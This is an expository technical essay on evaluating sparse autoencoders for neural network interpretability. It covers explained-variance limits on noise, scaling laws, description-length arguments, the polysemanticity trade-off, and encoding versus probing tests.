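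The formula ignores factors that grow only polynomially in $d/k$. These factors are large enough to matter, so the table also gives the limits from the full theorems for an explained variance of 0.8. The last column applies to random vectors in very high dimensions, where the dictionary is allowed to fail on a vanishing share of them.

| Active atoms | $n/d$ from the rough formula | Proven minimum | Enough for almost all random vectors |
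|---|---|---|---|
| $k = d/4$ | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| $k = d/10$ | 1,400 | 11 | 500 |
| $k = d/100$ | 4 × 10³⁴ | 10³¹ | 4 × 10³³ |

The dictionary in the last row would be too large to store, and an SAE with 20 active latents in a 2,304-dimensional space is even sparser than that row. At $k = d/4$, however, a dictionary of ordinary size can approximate almost anything, so an explained variance of 0.8 would be no evidence of structure.

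The sceptic is right that a large enough dictionary makes every signal sparse. Jeong and Kim proved that this happens if the dictionary grows exponentially with the dimension, however slowly. A simple greedy search, which picks the best atom, subtracts it and repeats on what is left, can then find a good approximation. But their formula also shows that real SAEs are far from this limit. With one active atom, reaching an explained variance of 0.8 on arbitrary vectors of length 2,304 would take about $10^{805}$ atoms.

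### The best possible score on pure noise

Gaussian noise, whose numbers are independent draws from a bell curve, has no features to find. If a dictionary could explain 0.8 of the variance of such noise, a score of 0.8 on real activations would mean little. Fletcher and colleagues proved a limit that holds for every dictionary of a given size. When all directions have equal variance,

$$\text{explained variance} \;\le\; 1 - \left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\left(\frac{k}{d}\right)^{\frac{k}{d-k}}\binom{n}{k}^{-\frac{2}{d-k}}$$

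Their proof treats the reconstruction as a compressed message. Naming 20 active atoms out of 73,728 takes about 262 bits, whereas describing 2,304 independent Gaussian numbers with a squared error of 20% takes at least 2,675 bits. Adding decimal places to the 20 latent values can't make up the difference, because it only gives a more precise position within the chosen 20-dimensional subspace. Akçakaya and Tarokh derived a similar limit for vectors of complex numbers in *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames*.

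For $d = 2{,}304$, $n = 73{,}728$ and $k = 20$, the three factors after the minus sign are 0.991, 0.959 and 0.853. Their product is 0.81, so no dictionary of that size can explain more than 0.19 of the noise. The last column below gives this bound for other values of $k$. The middle column gives the fraction of the noise that a fixed set of $k$ directions would explain, with no choice of atoms.

| Active atoms | Fixed directions ($k/d$) | Limit for any dictionary |
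|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 80 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 160 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| 320 | 0.14 | 0.92 |

A sharper version of the bound lowers these limits by less than 0.01. An explained variance of 0.8 is therefore far above the limit for this kind of noise with 20 active latents, and only slightly above it with 160. With 320, we can't use the bound to distinguish the activations from noise.

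A real SAE would do worse on noise than the limits in the table. Those limits hold even for a search through every possible set of $k$ atoms, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the best set in general. An SAE's encoder chooses its latents with just one matrix multiplication and a threshold. Its latents also can't be negative, whereas the limits are calculated for combinations that can subtract atoms. The gap between real activations and noise should therefore be wider than a comparison with the table suggests.

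Fletcher and colleagues tested the bound by exhaustive search in small cases, mostly with 4 to 10 dimensions. The errors followed the bound fairly closely, and random atoms did almost as well as atoms spread as evenly as possible. Well-spread dictionaries therefore fit noise about equally well, so that fit is no reason to prefer one to another.

SAEs trained on image models can score far above the limit for noise. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), five kinds of SAE with about 32 active latents explained between 0.93 and 0.96 of the variance in DINOv2-B's 768-dimensional activations. For noise with equal variance in every direction, the limit at that $L_0$ is 0.48 with a dictionary 4 times the dimension and 0.54 with one 16 times the dimension, so these activations are clearly different from such noise.

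That conclusion is weak because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Akçakaya and Tarokh assume that all directions are equally likely, which is the natural choice when one knows nothing about the signal. Suppose that 100 of the 2,304 directions contain 90% of the variance and that the activations are otherwise pure noise. A dictionary can concentrate its atoms on those 100 directions, and with 20 active atoms the limit on what it can explain rises from 0.19 to just under 0.9. A high score could then reflect only the unequal variances. *Principal component analysis*, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance, would have revealed these without any sparse features.

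For a fairer comparison, one would train an identical SAE on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the activations, so that the variance along each direction matches, and compare the two scores at the same $n$ and $L_0$. The difference would measure how much structure the SAE exploits beyond the covariance. Scoring a dictionary of random atoms on the real activations would separately test whether training had found better atoms. Both comparisons rely on $L_0$ as a measure of sparsity, although it is an average and may include latents that are active on most inputs.

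### Measured frontiers and scaling laws

If sparsity really restricts what an SAE can explain, error should fall only slowly as researchers add latents. Gao and colleagues measured this on GPT-4 in 2024, using SAEs of up to 16 million latents. They fitted the unexplained share of the variance, $L$, with the formula

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_n \log n + \gamma \log k \log n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k}$$

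The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on $n$, so it is the error that would remain with an unlimited number of latents. With their fitted constants, the formula gives these explained variances:

| Active latents | $n$ = 131,072 | $n$ = 16.8 million | Unlimited $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Multiplying the number of latents by 128 raises the explained variance by only 0.11 or 0.12. Extra latents help slightly more when more of them can be active. Doubling the number of latents cuts the removable part of the error by 11% with 32 active latents and by 14% with 128 active latents.

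A permanent error of 0.2 in the last column is an extrapolation from the dictionary sizes that Gao and colleagues trained, not a mathematical limit, since an infinitely large dictionary could in principle reconstruct everything. They expect the formula to hold only when $k$ is much smaller than $d$. They had not expected a permanent error, and suggested that activations contain something like unstructured noise, which takes so many atoms to approximate that the improvement is invisible at any practical size. This explanation agrees with the geometric argument.

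*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fitted an extended version of the formula to TopK SAEs with 16,000 to 65,000 latents, adding terms for reconstructions that use only the first part of the dictionary. The constant error in that fit is about 0.08 with 32 active latents, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reported that explained variance levels off at each dictionary size as training data increases.

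In the broadest test, Zaher and colleagues fitted the formula separately at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope collection. The rate of improvement varied with the geometry of the activations, so error does not depend only on $n$ and $k$. They measured geometric properties including *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways in which an activation can vary locally, and curvature, how quickly the set of activations bends away from a flat surface. Geometry predicted the rate at layers left out of the fit, but a layer's depth alone did not.

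Properties of real layers tend to change together, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial data sets in which they could set intrinsic dimension and curvature independently. Intrinsic dimension controlled how fast error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature controlled how much error remained at the largest size. This makes sense because a sum of a few fixed directions can follow a curve only in flat pieces. There is weaker evidence from the language models that some error would remain however large the dictionary became. Most layers have SAEs of only two shared sizes, too few to tell whether error is still falling slowly or has reached a floor, and only six layers per model have enough sizes to estimate a floor.

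These results support the view that explained variance depends on the activations and so isn't trivial, but they also make a good score harder to interpret. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses features that take up several dimensions, such as a quantity that the network represents along a curve. In one regime of the paper's model, an SAE keeps reducing its error by placing more latents along the same feature, and so finds far fewer features than it has latents. The paper leaves open whether SAEs trained on real networks are in that regime.

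### The error that remains

We can also look for structure in the unexplained part of the activations, which should be unpredictable if it is only noise. Engels and colleagues tested whether it was predictable in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. They subtracted each SAE's reconstruction from the activation, fit a linear regression to predict the remaining error vector from the original activation, and scored the predictions on held-out activations.

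The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear map can predict features that the SAE has missed if the network represents them as directions, so this part of the error might disappear as dictionaries grow. Some of it could also come from SAEs making their reconstructions too short, and the Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% too short. But that error would point in the same direction as the activation, and the predicted errors mostly pointed in other directions.

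In the middle layers, at a fixed $L_0$, the part that the regression could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew by more than a factor of ten, while the predictable part shrank. In other layers the unpredictable part fell somewhat, and allowing more active latents reduced it in every layer. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same words as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 16,000 latents, where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Both differences are small, but they suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer of the kind of features SAEs are designed to find. The unpredictable part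 still affects the model's performance, since each part raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

The error could come from a weak encoder, since an SAE doesn't search for the best set of atoms. To check, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoder with a greedy search that used the same number of active atoms. Unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%, and the unpredictable part hardly changed. A greedy search may miss the best set of atoms, but the result makes the encoder an unlikely source of most of the error.

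That leaves at least two explanations. Gao and colleagues suggested noise, while Engels and colleagues think the error may include nonlinear functions of features, which a sum of fixed directions can't capture. The curvature that Zaher and colleagues measured would have a similar effect. The outputs of SAEs from earlier in the network accounted for between 4% and 14% of the unpredictable error, so at least some of it isn't noise.

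## The case for counting the length of the whole description

A limit on $L_0$ restricts how many atoms an SAE can use at once, but not how many it can choose from. Minimizing $L_0$ at a fixed reconstruction error therefore favours ever wider dictionaries, up to one that copies the data, with one atom for each data point. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed instead minimizing the total number of bits needed to communicate the activations. This measure penalizes width, because specifying which atoms are active takes more bits when there are more to choose from.

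### Two-part codes

Suppose a sender has a network's activations and a receiver needs to reconstruct them to within an agreed error. The sender could transmit every number in every activation. With an SAE, the sender can instead transmit the decoder once and then only the latents for each activation, which the receiver uses to rebuild it. The decoder and latents form a *two-part code*, and their total number of bits is its *description length*. The *minimum description length* principle is to choose the model with the shortest description among those that reach the agreed error. Voita and Titov applied this principle to probes.

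To transmit the latents, the sender has to say which ones are active and how strongly. Naming one atom out of $n$ takes $\log_2 n$ bits, and its value takes $B$ more, so

$$\text{bits per activation} \;\le\; L_0\,(B + \log_2 n)$$

This is an upper bound because a sender could save bits by giving common latents shorter codes. Lowering $L_0$ shortens the message, while doubling the dictionary's size adds one bit per active latent.

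Ayonrinde and colleagues want a short description, but they also require *independent additivity*, which means that the explanation of several active latents together is the sum of their separate explanations. Without this requirement, a powerful nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but nobody could then interpret one latent without knowing the values of the others. An SAE's decoder meets the requirement because it is linear.

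### Counting the bits for GPT-2

Their worked example is an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It has about 25,000 latents, and *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia* lists its $L_0$ as 65.47 and its explained variance as 92.57%. With $L_0$ rounded to 65 and 7 bits per value, the bound is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits.

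For the opposite extreme, Ayonrinde and colleagues imagined a dictionary with one atom for every possible input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training texts were 128 tokens long, so the dictionary would have $50{,}257^{128}$ atoms. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, which would make it the longest of the three.

The formula in *Interpretability as Compression* gives a much smaller number than the published figure. Naming one atom takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 = 1,999 bits, and adding 7 bits for its value makes 2,006. The published figure is 1,999 multiplied by 7. A reader of the forum version noticed the discrepancy, and the reply confirmed the multiplication but added that even 1,999 is more than 1,405.

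| Description of one token's activation | Published bits | Bits from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One atom per possible input | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The SAE still has the shortest description, but its advantage over the extreme dictionary falls from a factor of 10 to 1.4. The comparison between the extreme dictionary and the raw activation reverses, with the dictionary now needing far fewer bits.

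Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the alternatives, since the SAE loses about 7% of the variance and they treat the other two descriptions as lossless. By the formula for Gaussian noise, an ideal code could send any 768 numbers with a squared error of 7.4% in at most 1,440 bits, barely more than the SAE's 1,405. The SAE's figure is also too high, because the bound includes the bits for listing the active atoms in a particular order, which the receiver doesn't need. Naming an unordered set of 65 atoms takes 648 bits rather than 950, which brings the SAE down to about 1,100.

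At equal error, the SAE saves about 340 bits per token rather than 4,000. This estimate assumes equal variance in every direction. With unequal variances, the ideal code needs fewer than 1,440 bits, and the saving might disappear. The published comparison is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2's activations are sparse. Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the activations would be a fairer baseline, as they would be for explained variance.

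### The cost of the dictionary

None of these figures includes the decoder, which is the second part of the message. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out because the sender transmits it only once, so the number of bits it adds per activation shrinks towards zero as the data set grows. This is true only if the dictionary does not grow with the data.

Suppose a researcher has stored the activations for a billion tokens and uses each of them as an atom. Identifying an atom takes 30 bits, because it is one of a billion stored activations rather than one of $50{,}257^{128}$ possible inputs. With 7 more bits for the value, each token takes about 37 bits. If only the latents counted, this description would be 38 times shorter than the SAE's. But the receiver also needs the atoms, and each atom is 768 numbers used for only one token. Including them adds 5,376 bits per token, for a total of 5,413,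 which is slightly more than sending the raw activations.

The SAE's dictionary is short by comparison. At 7 bits per entry, 25,000 atoms of length 768 take 134 million bits. Each token saves 3,971 bits compared with the raw activation, so the total savings exceed the dictionary's length after about 34,000 tokens. If the savings are measured against the ideal code at equal error, this takes about 400,000 tokens. The model card *GPT2 Small SAEs* lists 300 million training tokens, over which the dictionary adds less than half a bit per token.

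Storing a dictionary of realistic size therefore adds little to the description length, and most of the extra length from a wider dictionary comes from specifying which atoms are active. Doubling Bloom's dictionary would add only 65 bits per token under the bound, and the larger dictionary would still give a shorter description if it reached the same error with 62 active latents instead of 65.

If a dictionary just stores copies of its training data, counting the bits needed to store it reveals the problem even when it is tested on that same data. Testing on held-out data also reveals the problem, without counting those bits, because the nearest stored atom leaves an error that the sender must use more bits to correct.

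A universal dictionary would pass the held-out test, but specifying which atom it uses would take many bits. For vectors of length 2,304, an explained variance of 0.8 requires roughly $10^{805}$ atoms. Picking one of them takes about 2,670 bits, almost exactly what it takes to describe Gaussian noise of that length directly with the same error. A wide enough dictionary can therefore reduce $L_0$ to 1 on pure noise without compressing the noise. The best argument for counting bits is that the sceptic's universal dictionary gains no advantage under that measure.

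### Description lengths measured on images

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs on the images themselves rather than on a network's activations, varied the width and $L_0$, and compared SAEs with the same mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. They then rounded the latent values as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing the error, which left about 5 bits for each non-zero value. They replaced the simple bound with the entropy of each latent's rounded values, which is the average number of bits needed when the sender knows how often each value occurs.

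They describe three regimes:

- Narrow SAEs with many active latents had long descriptions because there were so many values to send. Their atoms looked like small fragments of digits or, at the extreme, like the dense patterns that principal component analysis finds.
- Very wide SAEs with few active latents also had long descriptions, because it took many bits to say which latents were active. Their atoms resembled whole digits from the data set.
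- The shortest description lay in between, with atoms that looked like pen strokes and could be part of several different digits.

The result supports the principle, since strokes are a sensible way to break up handwriting, but Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the atoms by eye and used only one simple data set. They also left out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which are numerous enough to matter here. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so at 5 bits per entry every thousand atoms would add 65 bits per image. Including these bits would have counted further against the widest SAEs, which memorised digits.

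Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (*Structuring Sparsity*, 2026) applied a fuller count to DINOv3, an image model with 768-dimensional activations. They wanted to compare SAEs with dictionaries made of *blocks*, small groups of atoms that switch on together. A block can represent a feature that varies in several dimensions, such as the orientation of a curve. Explained variance rose whenever they added blocks, let more of them be active or made each one larger, so it couldn't settle the comparison.

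They therefore added up the lengths of four parts of the description: the names of the active blocks, the values inside them, the correction for the remaining error, and the dictionary, whose length they divided by the number of activations. They measured the remaining error on held-out activations. To decide how much error to allow, they coarsened the activations until the model's performance got worse. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected down to an explained variance of about 0.8, but depth estimation needed about 0.9.

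Blocks save bits mainly because specifying which blocks are active takes fewer bits than specifying which individual atoms are. Choosing 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes 164 bits. If each block has three atoms, an ordinary SAE with the same atoms and the same number of active values must choose 48 out of 24,576, which takes 497 bits. In the design that keeps the atoms within a block at right angles, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single atoms at every dictionary width and sparsity, and blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest. In a design with unconstrained atoms, the best block size was between one and three dimensions. The differences near the minimum are small, and Fel and colleagues trust the direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

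Researchers can also penalize atoms during training instead of comparing finished SAEs. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for each atom equal to its largest coefficient anywhere in the data set. An unused atom adds nothing to the total penalty, and an atom used for only one input adds its full coefficient for that input.

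Entropy can also be used to count features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) computed each latent's share of the total activation and took the exponential of the entropy of those shares. Two latents with equal shares count as two features, while two with shares of 99% and 1% count as 1.06. With suitable regularization, the count converged as they enlarged the dictionary. If that holds generally, a wider dictionary need not inflate the estimated number of features in the network.

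### Efficient codes that mix concepts

A short description can still use the wrong features. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that when concepts often occur together, the most efficient SAE will combine them in one atom. They borrow two terms from the theory of compression. The *rate* is the cost of the message, which they measure by $L_0$, and the *distortion* is the mean squared error. To these they add *polysemanticity*, the extent to which atoms mix concepts:

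$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(1 - \max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(a_i, v_\ell)\Bigr)$$

Here $a_i$ is an atom, $v_\ell$ is the true direction of a concept, and the cosine measures how closely they align. An atom that points exactly along one concept contributes 0, and one halfway between two perpendicular concepts contributes 0.5.

Their general theorem concerns the lowest rate an SAE can reach within given limits on distortion and polysemanticity. Tightening the limit on polysemanticity can never lower that rate, because it leaves fewer SAEs to choose from and adds no new ones. The theorem needs no assumptions about the data, but under it the increase in rate from separating concepts could be zero.

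To show that the penalty can be positive, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts have perpendicular directions and are either fully present or absent, that the SAE has no constant terms, and that every atom is a plain sum of one or more concepts. In an SAE that keeps concepts separate, each concept present in an input adds either one active latent or, if the SAE leaves it out, one unit of squared error. Rate and distortion therefore add up to the average number of concepts present.

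Suppose an SAE has only two atoms to represent three concepts, A, B and C. A and B occur together in 30% of inputs, A alone in 10%, B alone in 10%, C alone in 40%, and none of them in the remaining 10%. An SAE with one atom for B and one for C misses A in 40% of inputs, so its error is 0.4, and its $L_0$ is 0.8. An SAE with one atom for A and B together and one for C makes an error only when A or B occurs alone, so its error is 0.2, and its $L_0$ is 0.7. Mixing A and B therefore lowers both the error and $L_0$.

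In this setting, replacing the atom for B with one for A and B together lowers the error if B occurs with A more often than without it. Mencattini and colleagues emphasise that this condition depends on how often the concepts occur together, not on whether they are correlated, so two common concepts can meet it by chance. But two rare concepts could hardly meet it unless they were strongly correlated.

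They also trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, so the concepts' directions couldn't all be perpendicular. There too, SAEs that had to keep concepts separate needed more active latents or made larger errors. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) similarly concluded that an SAE with the wrong $L_0$ fails to separate a language model's underlying features.

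Polysemanticity can't be computed for a real network, because nobody has the list of true concepts. Researchers use substitute metrics, and Mencattini and colleagues checked nine of them from the benchmark SAEBench on SAEs trained on Gemma activations. They compared pairs in which one SAE had a lower $L_0$ and a lower error than the other, or was lower on one and tied on the other. If greater efficiency makes SAEs less interpretable, the more efficient SAE should look more polysemantic. They counted how often it scored as less polysemantic on each metric, which would happen half the time with random scores.

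| Metric | TopK SAEs | ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Feature absorption | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Feature splitting | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Automated interpretation, in which a language model judges how well latents can be explained, disagreed with the prediction most often. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that it may be an unreliable measure of polysemanticity. But their theorem compares only the best possible SAEs under each pair of limits. One trained SAE can be sparser, more accurate and more interpretable than another because its training went better. The frequent disagreement could mean that the metric is wrong, or that the trade-off has little influence on SAEs as people train them now.

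### What counting bits changes

A defender of description length can reply that the theorem counts active atoms rather than bits. Mencattini and colleagues measure the rate by $L_0$, which leaves out the bits needed to identify the active atoms. They also explicitly exclude the SAE's parameters, and so the bits needed to store the atoms.

Whether counting the whole description would favour separate concepts depends on the code. In the example above, an SAE with enough atoms to make no errors could have three, for A, B and C, or it could add a fourth for A and B together, used whenever both occur.

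| | Separate atoms | With a combined atom |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 3 | 4 |
| $L_0$ | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Bits, coding each latent separately | 2.91 | 2.79 |
| Bits, coding all latents jointly | 2.05 | 2.05 |

The redundant fourth atom looks like a clear improvement when measured by $L_0$. It also saves a few bits if the sender codes each latent separately, but it would add bits if A and B overlapped less. This gives a rule for when to split a feature. A joint code removes this saving because the sender transmits the same information with either dictionary, which is which of the five situations occurred. The three-atom dictionary then has the shorter total description because it has one fewer atom to store.

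The drawback of this reply is that a fully joint code doesn't let people understand each latent separately, which is why Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the description lengths of separate latents instead. They allow a compromise for hierarchies, in which the sender transmits one latent only when another is active. The blocks that Fel and colleagues use also exploit dependence between atoms without coding everything jointly.

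The four-atom dictionary shows that extra atoms don't remove the incentive to mix concepts as long as only $L_0$ counts. So it isn't enough for the defender to object that the two-atom SAE had too few atoms for its three concepts, whereas real SAEs are overcomplete. Nobody knows how many concepts a network has, so even an overcomplete SAE may have too few atoms.

More importantly, the objection concerns only one of the two ways a test can be trivial. If an SAE describes activations in fewer bits than the best code for Gaussian vectors with the same covariance, even after counting the bits needed to describe its dictionary, the activations have structure beyond their covariance. This is evidence about the network even if every atom mixes two concepts. To test whether the atoms match particular concepts, researchers need to specify those concepts independently of the dictionary.

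## The case that predicting activations is a stricter test than probing

If researchers fix the features before looking at the activations, they can't enlarge the dictionary afterwards to fit them, and most of the sceptic's constructions stop working. Some neuroscientists also argue that an encoding test with fixed features is harder to pass than a probe. The features get a full score on an encoding test only if they account for the whole activation, whereas a probe can succeed while ignoring nearly all of it.

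### Why a probe can ignore most of the activation

In *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011) imagined a researcher who tries one feature set after another on the same brain region. With encoding models, the researcher can stop once a feature set predicts all the variance that isn't noise, because nothing remains for other features to explain. Probes provide no such stopping point, since reading one set of properties perfectly from the region doesn't rule out reading another set just as well. Naselaris and colleagues concluded that only encoding can give a complete description of what a region represents.

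To see how far apart the two tests can be, suppose an activation has 100 numbers, each either 1 or −1, and each number independently records a different yes-or-no property of the input. A linear probe for the first property needs only the sign of the first number, so it is right every time. In the encoding test, that property predicts the first number exactly and is no help with the other 99. Each number has a variance of 1, so

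$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{99}{100} = 0.01$$

Both results would be the same if the properties lay along any 100 perpendicular directions instead of the coordinates.

The example also shows that successful probes can far outnumber the independent facts in an activation. A linear probe can detect whether the first two properties are both present by checking whether the first two numbers add up to 2. There are 4,950 such pairs, so counting the 100 single-property probes, a researcher could report 5,050 perfect probes for an activation that holds 100 independent facts. In an encoding test, each pair explains only 0.67% of the variance on its own and adds nothing once the regression includes its two properties.

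Naselaris and colleagues used encoding models to compare two ways of describing photographs that people had viewed in a scanner, by their local stripes and edges or by the category of scene. The stripes and edges predicted brain activity better in early visual areas, and the categories predicted it better in higher ones. Probes would not have scored the two descriptions on a common scale.

Naselaris and colleagues see very little difference between the tests when the only question is whether a region contains some information about a property. A feature that reliably predicts even 1% of the variance on new data must be at least partly readable from the activations. Kriegeskorte and Douglas agree, and they see the advantage of encoding in comparing whole theories of how a region computes its responses. *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (2025) makes a similar distinction between decoding,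 which measures what information is present, and encoding, which measures how neural activity represents it.

### Small features can still control the output

An encoding test weights features by how much variance they explain, but the later layers may rely most on a feature that explains little. If those layers use only the first of the 100 numbers, the other 99 properties together explain 99% of the variance but do not affect the output.

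Naselaris and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness of encoding models: they predict brain activity, which can't be compared with behaviour without a further model connecting the two. A probe predicts the stimulus or the task, so researchers can compare its predictions directly with what a person did on each trial.

A successful probe doesn't show that a network uses the property being probed. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the task. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense. On one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give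 50%.

Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of network from random word vectors and trained it on the full data, the probe's accuracy on tense was 61.4% instead of 82.5%. An encoding test would not have shown that the task didn't need tense, because any trace of tense that a linear probe can read also explains some of the variance in the activations.

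*Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) therefore reserves the word "representation" for information that other brain regions actually use. Neither kind of test can show that information is used by observation alone. Researchers have to change the activity and see whether behaviour changes, which is much easier in a neural network than in a brain.

### The feature fallacy

The claim that encoding can produce a complete list of features has a more basic problem. Different lists can make exactly the same predictions. In the toy case with four words, the animal and plural features explained 0.83 of the variance. We can replace them with their sum and their difference:

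| Word | Animal + plural | Animal − plural | Predicted first two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| chairs | 1 | −1 | 0, 2 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 4, 0 |
| dogs | 2 | 0 | 4, 2 |

The original regression predicted the first number as 4 × animal and the second as 2 × plural. The new one predicts the first as 2 × sum + 2 × difference and the second as sum − difference. Every prediction is the same, so the score is still 0.83, although "animal plus plural" is an odd thing for a network to represent. The score would also be the same for any other two weighted sums from which we could recover the original features.

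A good score is evidence for the *space* the features span, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the temptation to treat it as evidence for the particular features in the regression, a mistake that Diedrichsen called the *feature fallacy*. The score can still favour one hypothesis over another when the two span different spaces. But if the researcher imagined by Naselaris and colleagues reaches the maximum score, infinitely many other lists of features would have reached it too, so perfect encoding has the same ambiguity that Naselaris and colleagues found in perfect decoding.

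Most encoding tests penalise large weights. Ridge regression, for example, penalises the sum of the squared weights. The squared weights total 4² + 2² = 20 for animal and plural, but only 10 for their sum and difference, because those features vary more and need smaller weights. The penalty therefore shrinks the two sets of predictions by different amounts, so their scores can differ.

But dividing the sum and the difference by √2 brings the total back to 20 and restores the tie. This is an instance of a general rule. If $\phi$ is the list of feature values, $W$ the weights and $Q$ any rotation, then

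$$(WQ^{\top})(Q\phi) = W\phi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert WQ^{\top}\rVert^2 = \lVert W\rVert^2$$

The rotated features give the same predictions at the same penalty. Adding the penalty narrows the recombinations that score as well as the original features from all invertible ones to rotations, but there are still infinitely many rotations.

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte explain why the ambiguity has this form. Using a ridge penalty amounts to assuming that the weights are random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, so the penalty is part of the hypothesis under test. Under that assumption, a feature set predicts how similar the responses to any two inputs should be, and the test can't distinguish feature sets that predict the same similarities. For example, two uncorrelated features with variances 3 and 1 are equivalent to two features that each have variance 2 and have a correlation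 of 0.5, although the two pairs could have quite different meanings.

Counting active features does break the tie in the toy case. Animal and plural average one non-zero value per word, compared with 1.25 for their sum and difference. An ordinary ridge regression ignores this count, which is one reason sparsity matters for claims about individual features. For large feature sets, Ivanova and colleagues describe a more modest approach, which is to interpret the set as a whole and make no claims about individual features.

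### Predicting binary digits from decimal digits

Features can also predict activations fairly well when the network uses a different code, if the two codes are systematically related. Neuroscientists demonstrated this with a simulation in which the stimuli were the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999. The "brain activity" for each number was its 17 binary digits, and the features were its five decimal digits. They fitted a linear regression on 90% of the numbers and used it to predict the binary digits of the other 10%.

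For each held-out number, they ranked the patterns of all the held-out numbers by how close they were to the prediction. On average, the true pattern was closer than 70% of the others, compared with 50% by chance. A neuroscientist who didn't know how the patterns were made might have concluded that this brain area stores decimal digits.

Most of the predictions are poor, which the ranking doesn't show. The first binary digit is 1 for numbers from 65,536 upwards, so it depends roughly on the number's size, and the decimal digits explain 68% of its variance. The last binary digit depends on whether the number is odd, and a weighted sum of the decimal digits explains only 3% of its variance. Across all 17 binary digits, the decimal digits explain less than 5% of the variance. A researcher who reported this figure would have good reason to suspect that the decimal digits were the wrong features,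 but one who reported only that the predictions were "significantly above chance" could mistake them for a success.

A low score can count against the features only because the map from features to activations is restricted to be simple. If each value of each decimal digit has its own 0-or-1 indicator, even a linear regression can predict the last binary digit exactly, by giving a weight of 1 to the indicators for odd values of the last decimal digit. A flexible nonlinear map could convert decimal to binary and reach an explained variance of 1 on every binary digit.

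### Hypothesised features in GPT-2

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tested fixed features in a language model and then changed the activations to see whether the model used them. They used GPT-2 Small and gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right next word is "Mary". Earlier research had traced this ability to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. It had also suggested that three attributes matter: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first.

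Makelov and colleagues averaged activations over 20,000 sentences to get a vector for each attribute value, then rebuilt each activation from three of these vectors. They didn't fit a strength for each vector on each sentence, so the features had less freedom than an SAE's latents. GPT-2 still largely kept its preference for the right name when they replaced the heads' activations with the reconstructions.

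To test control, the researchers subtracted the vector for one attribute value and added the vector for another, such as replacing "Mary" with a different name. They compared GPT-2's prediction after this edit with its prediction when given activations from a sentence that contained the new value. The two predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. For the repeated name, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because leaving the activations unchanged often gave the same agreement. For the other attributes, it is good evidence that the model uses the directions, and a high explained variance couldn't have provided that evidence.

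The SAEs did worse on the same tests. Makelov and colleagues trained some on the task sentences and others on ordinary web text. The SAEs trained on the task sentences reconstructed the activations less accurately than the three hypothesised attributes did, and editing them gave less control even with changes to more features. Those trained on web text often needed changes to 32 or more features, and an edit that large might discard most of the reconstruction.

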